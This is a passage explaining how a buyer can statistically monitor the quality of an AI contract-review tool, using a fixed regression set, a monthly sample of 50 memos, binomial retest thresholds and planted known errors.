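The regression set can reveal a change that the seller didn't announce. Suppose the tool's memos on six of the 40 contracts go from acceptable to unacceptable, and none goes the other way. If the tool were as good as before, each switch would be equally likely in either direction, and all six would be for the worse only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This calculation works only if the analysts choose the 40 contracts at random, including some that the tool failed. If they keep only its successes, every switch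 has to be for the worse, and random variation will look like decline.

A buyer can't tell from a fixed set of test tasks whether the work has changed, and the seller may eventually tune the tool to those tasks. The monthly sample of current work addresses both problems, and comparing its results with those from the fixed set helps the buyer find the cause when something goes wrong.

| Regression set | Monthly sample | Likely explanation |
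|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model or harness has changed |
| Unchanged | Worse | The contracts, files or analysts' requests have changed |
| Better | Unchanged | The seller may have tuned the tool to the regression set |

Reviewing 50 memos a month takes 25 hours and costs €15,000 a year. That is about a fifth of the €78,500 worth of time the tool would save on 3,000 contracts.

### How many rejections should trigger a retest

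If the true acceptance rate is exactly the agreed 80%, the analysts will reject ten of the 50 memos each month on average, and often more by chance. The probability of at least *r* rejections is the sum of C(50, *i*) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8⁵⁰⁻ⁱ for *i* from *r* to 50, where C(50, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* memos from 50. A spreadsheet's binomial function can calculate this.

| Rejections that trigger a retest | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of an alarm in a month if the true rate falls to 70% | If it falls to 60% |
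|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 42% | Over 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 15 or more | 6% | 53% | 55% | 95% |
| 16 or more | 3% | 31% | 43% | 90% |
| 18 or more | 0.6% | 7% | 22% | 76% |

Sixteen or more rejections in a month is a reasonable threshold for a retest. A tool that just meets the agreed rate would reach it by chance about once in 32 months on average. The chance is lower for a tool that is better than the contract requires, at about 0.2% a month if its true rate is 85%. Retesting after every month with more than ten rejections would be wasteful, because a tool that just meets the agreed rate would trigger a retest in about five months out of twelve.

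Nearly a third of buyers with a satisfactory tool would get a false alarm within a year, so 16 rejections should trigger only a larger retest. The seller should owe a refund only if the tool also fails that retest.

The rule detects a collapse quickly but can be slow to detect a smaller decline. If the rate falls to 70%, the chance of an alarm within three months is 82%, compared with a 9% chance of a false alarm if the rate stays at 80%. Combining a stricter monthly rule with a quarterly total works better. If the buyer retests after 18 rejections in one month or 40 out of 150 in a quarter, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5% per quarter. If the rate falls to 70% at the start of a quarter, the quarterly total alone has about an 84% chance of triggering a retest by the end of that quarter.

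These figures assume a random sample and independent errors. If many of the month's contracts come from one template, a single misunderstanding could produce a dozen rejections and a false alarm. Careless reviewing can hide a real decline. Suppose the true share of acceptable memos falls to 70%, but busy analysts catch only 70% of the bad ones. They will reject only 21% of all memos, and the chance of reaching the 16 rejections that trigger an alarm in a given month drops from 43% to about 5%. The buyer should therefore keep planting a few known errors in the monthly sample.
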